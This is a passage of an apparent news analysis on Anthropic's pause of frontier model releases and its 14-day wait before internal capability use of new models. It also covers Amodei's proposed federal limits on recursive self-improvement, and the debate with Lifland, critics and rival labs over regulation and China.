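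It had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. Dearnaley counts this among several sacrifices that make the announcement more than a delay. It is stronger evidence of restraint than the delay, because an idle week in the training schedule may not set the company back, while researchers who work on monitoring aren't working on the next product.

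Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm that anything moved. The newsletter still believes that something did, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and needed its chips for the later stages anyway. The three training runs it completed between July and October make this quite plausible. A third commenter, Jacob Young, expects that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. That is a reason to doubt outright deception, but the pause could still have fallen in a convenient gap in the schedule.

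Tech Trenches also notes that little changed for customers. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the shares began trading. The later pause in general releases could cost more, since over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. If the pause lasts into spring, the company will be relying on ageing models while Google and OpenAI release new ones. As of early December, the pause is too recent to have put the company in that position.

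The 14-day wait may have a larger effect than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter, because it applies to every new model that advances the frontier and temporarily removes the internal benefit that lets a company lose little by withholding a model. If it had applied to the three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, the company's newest model at the time would have been off limits for capability research for about six weeks of those four months. Lifland estimates that keeping up such a wait as progress accelerates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

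During those 14 days, staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Anthropic decides which projects qualify, and some work, such as software that trains models more reliably, helps with both safety and capability. Older models also remain available, so research slows only by as much as the newest model would have sped it up compared with the previous one.

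### Proposals for shared limits

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because one careless developer can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. He also wants it to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and create a power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities.

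The speed limit would work like Anthropic's own wait but last longer. For 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period. Amodei would also require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally. Checks tied to a sale would miss the models that METR found most useful to Anthropic.

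OpenAI has backed the general idea with less detail. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for such rules that month, in addition to its chief scientist's proposal for a coordinated voluntary slowdown.

A voluntary arrangement between companies could start within weeks, while a law could take years. But each company could leave the arrangement once it expected a decisive lead, which is when restraint would matter most. Amodei's evaluators would help with either approach, because rivals can't otherwise see what a company is doing with a model it hasn't released.

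Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office". Freedom Bunker relays his argument that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut out everyone else. He also complains that nobody has a plan for overseeing the regulators.

The first complaint is only partly right. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would have few rules to follow, while one that wanted to build a frontier model would face heavy costs. A speed limit also tends to keep the leaders in their current order, which suits Anthropic. But a company whose own models have doubled its pace gives up a great deal when it agrees not to use them for three months.

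Lifland accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements about which models are safe enough, but he prefers that to leaving the decision to companies that profit from release. He would cap the compute that companies use for AI research so that pacing doesn't depend mainly on those judgements. A regulator could measure that compute without deciding whether a model is safe.

He also thinks the proposed wait is too short. His group estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days per model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

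China is the main reason the two disagree about going further. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. A five-month delay would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a 12-month one. Lifland believes making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than any American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, then resume slowly if the talks failed.

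Like Amodei, thezvi thinks a US federal bill should leave states free to go further, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a developer from being sued for negligence. Both think liability alone isn't enough.

President Trump has told developers that they can't risk slowing down because whoever wins in AI wins overall, NDTV reports. The accord that Anthropic and other companies signed with him in September leaves them to police themselves. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, with calls for new restrictions growing. Unless Congress acts, the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, which calls it an experiment and can end it at any time.
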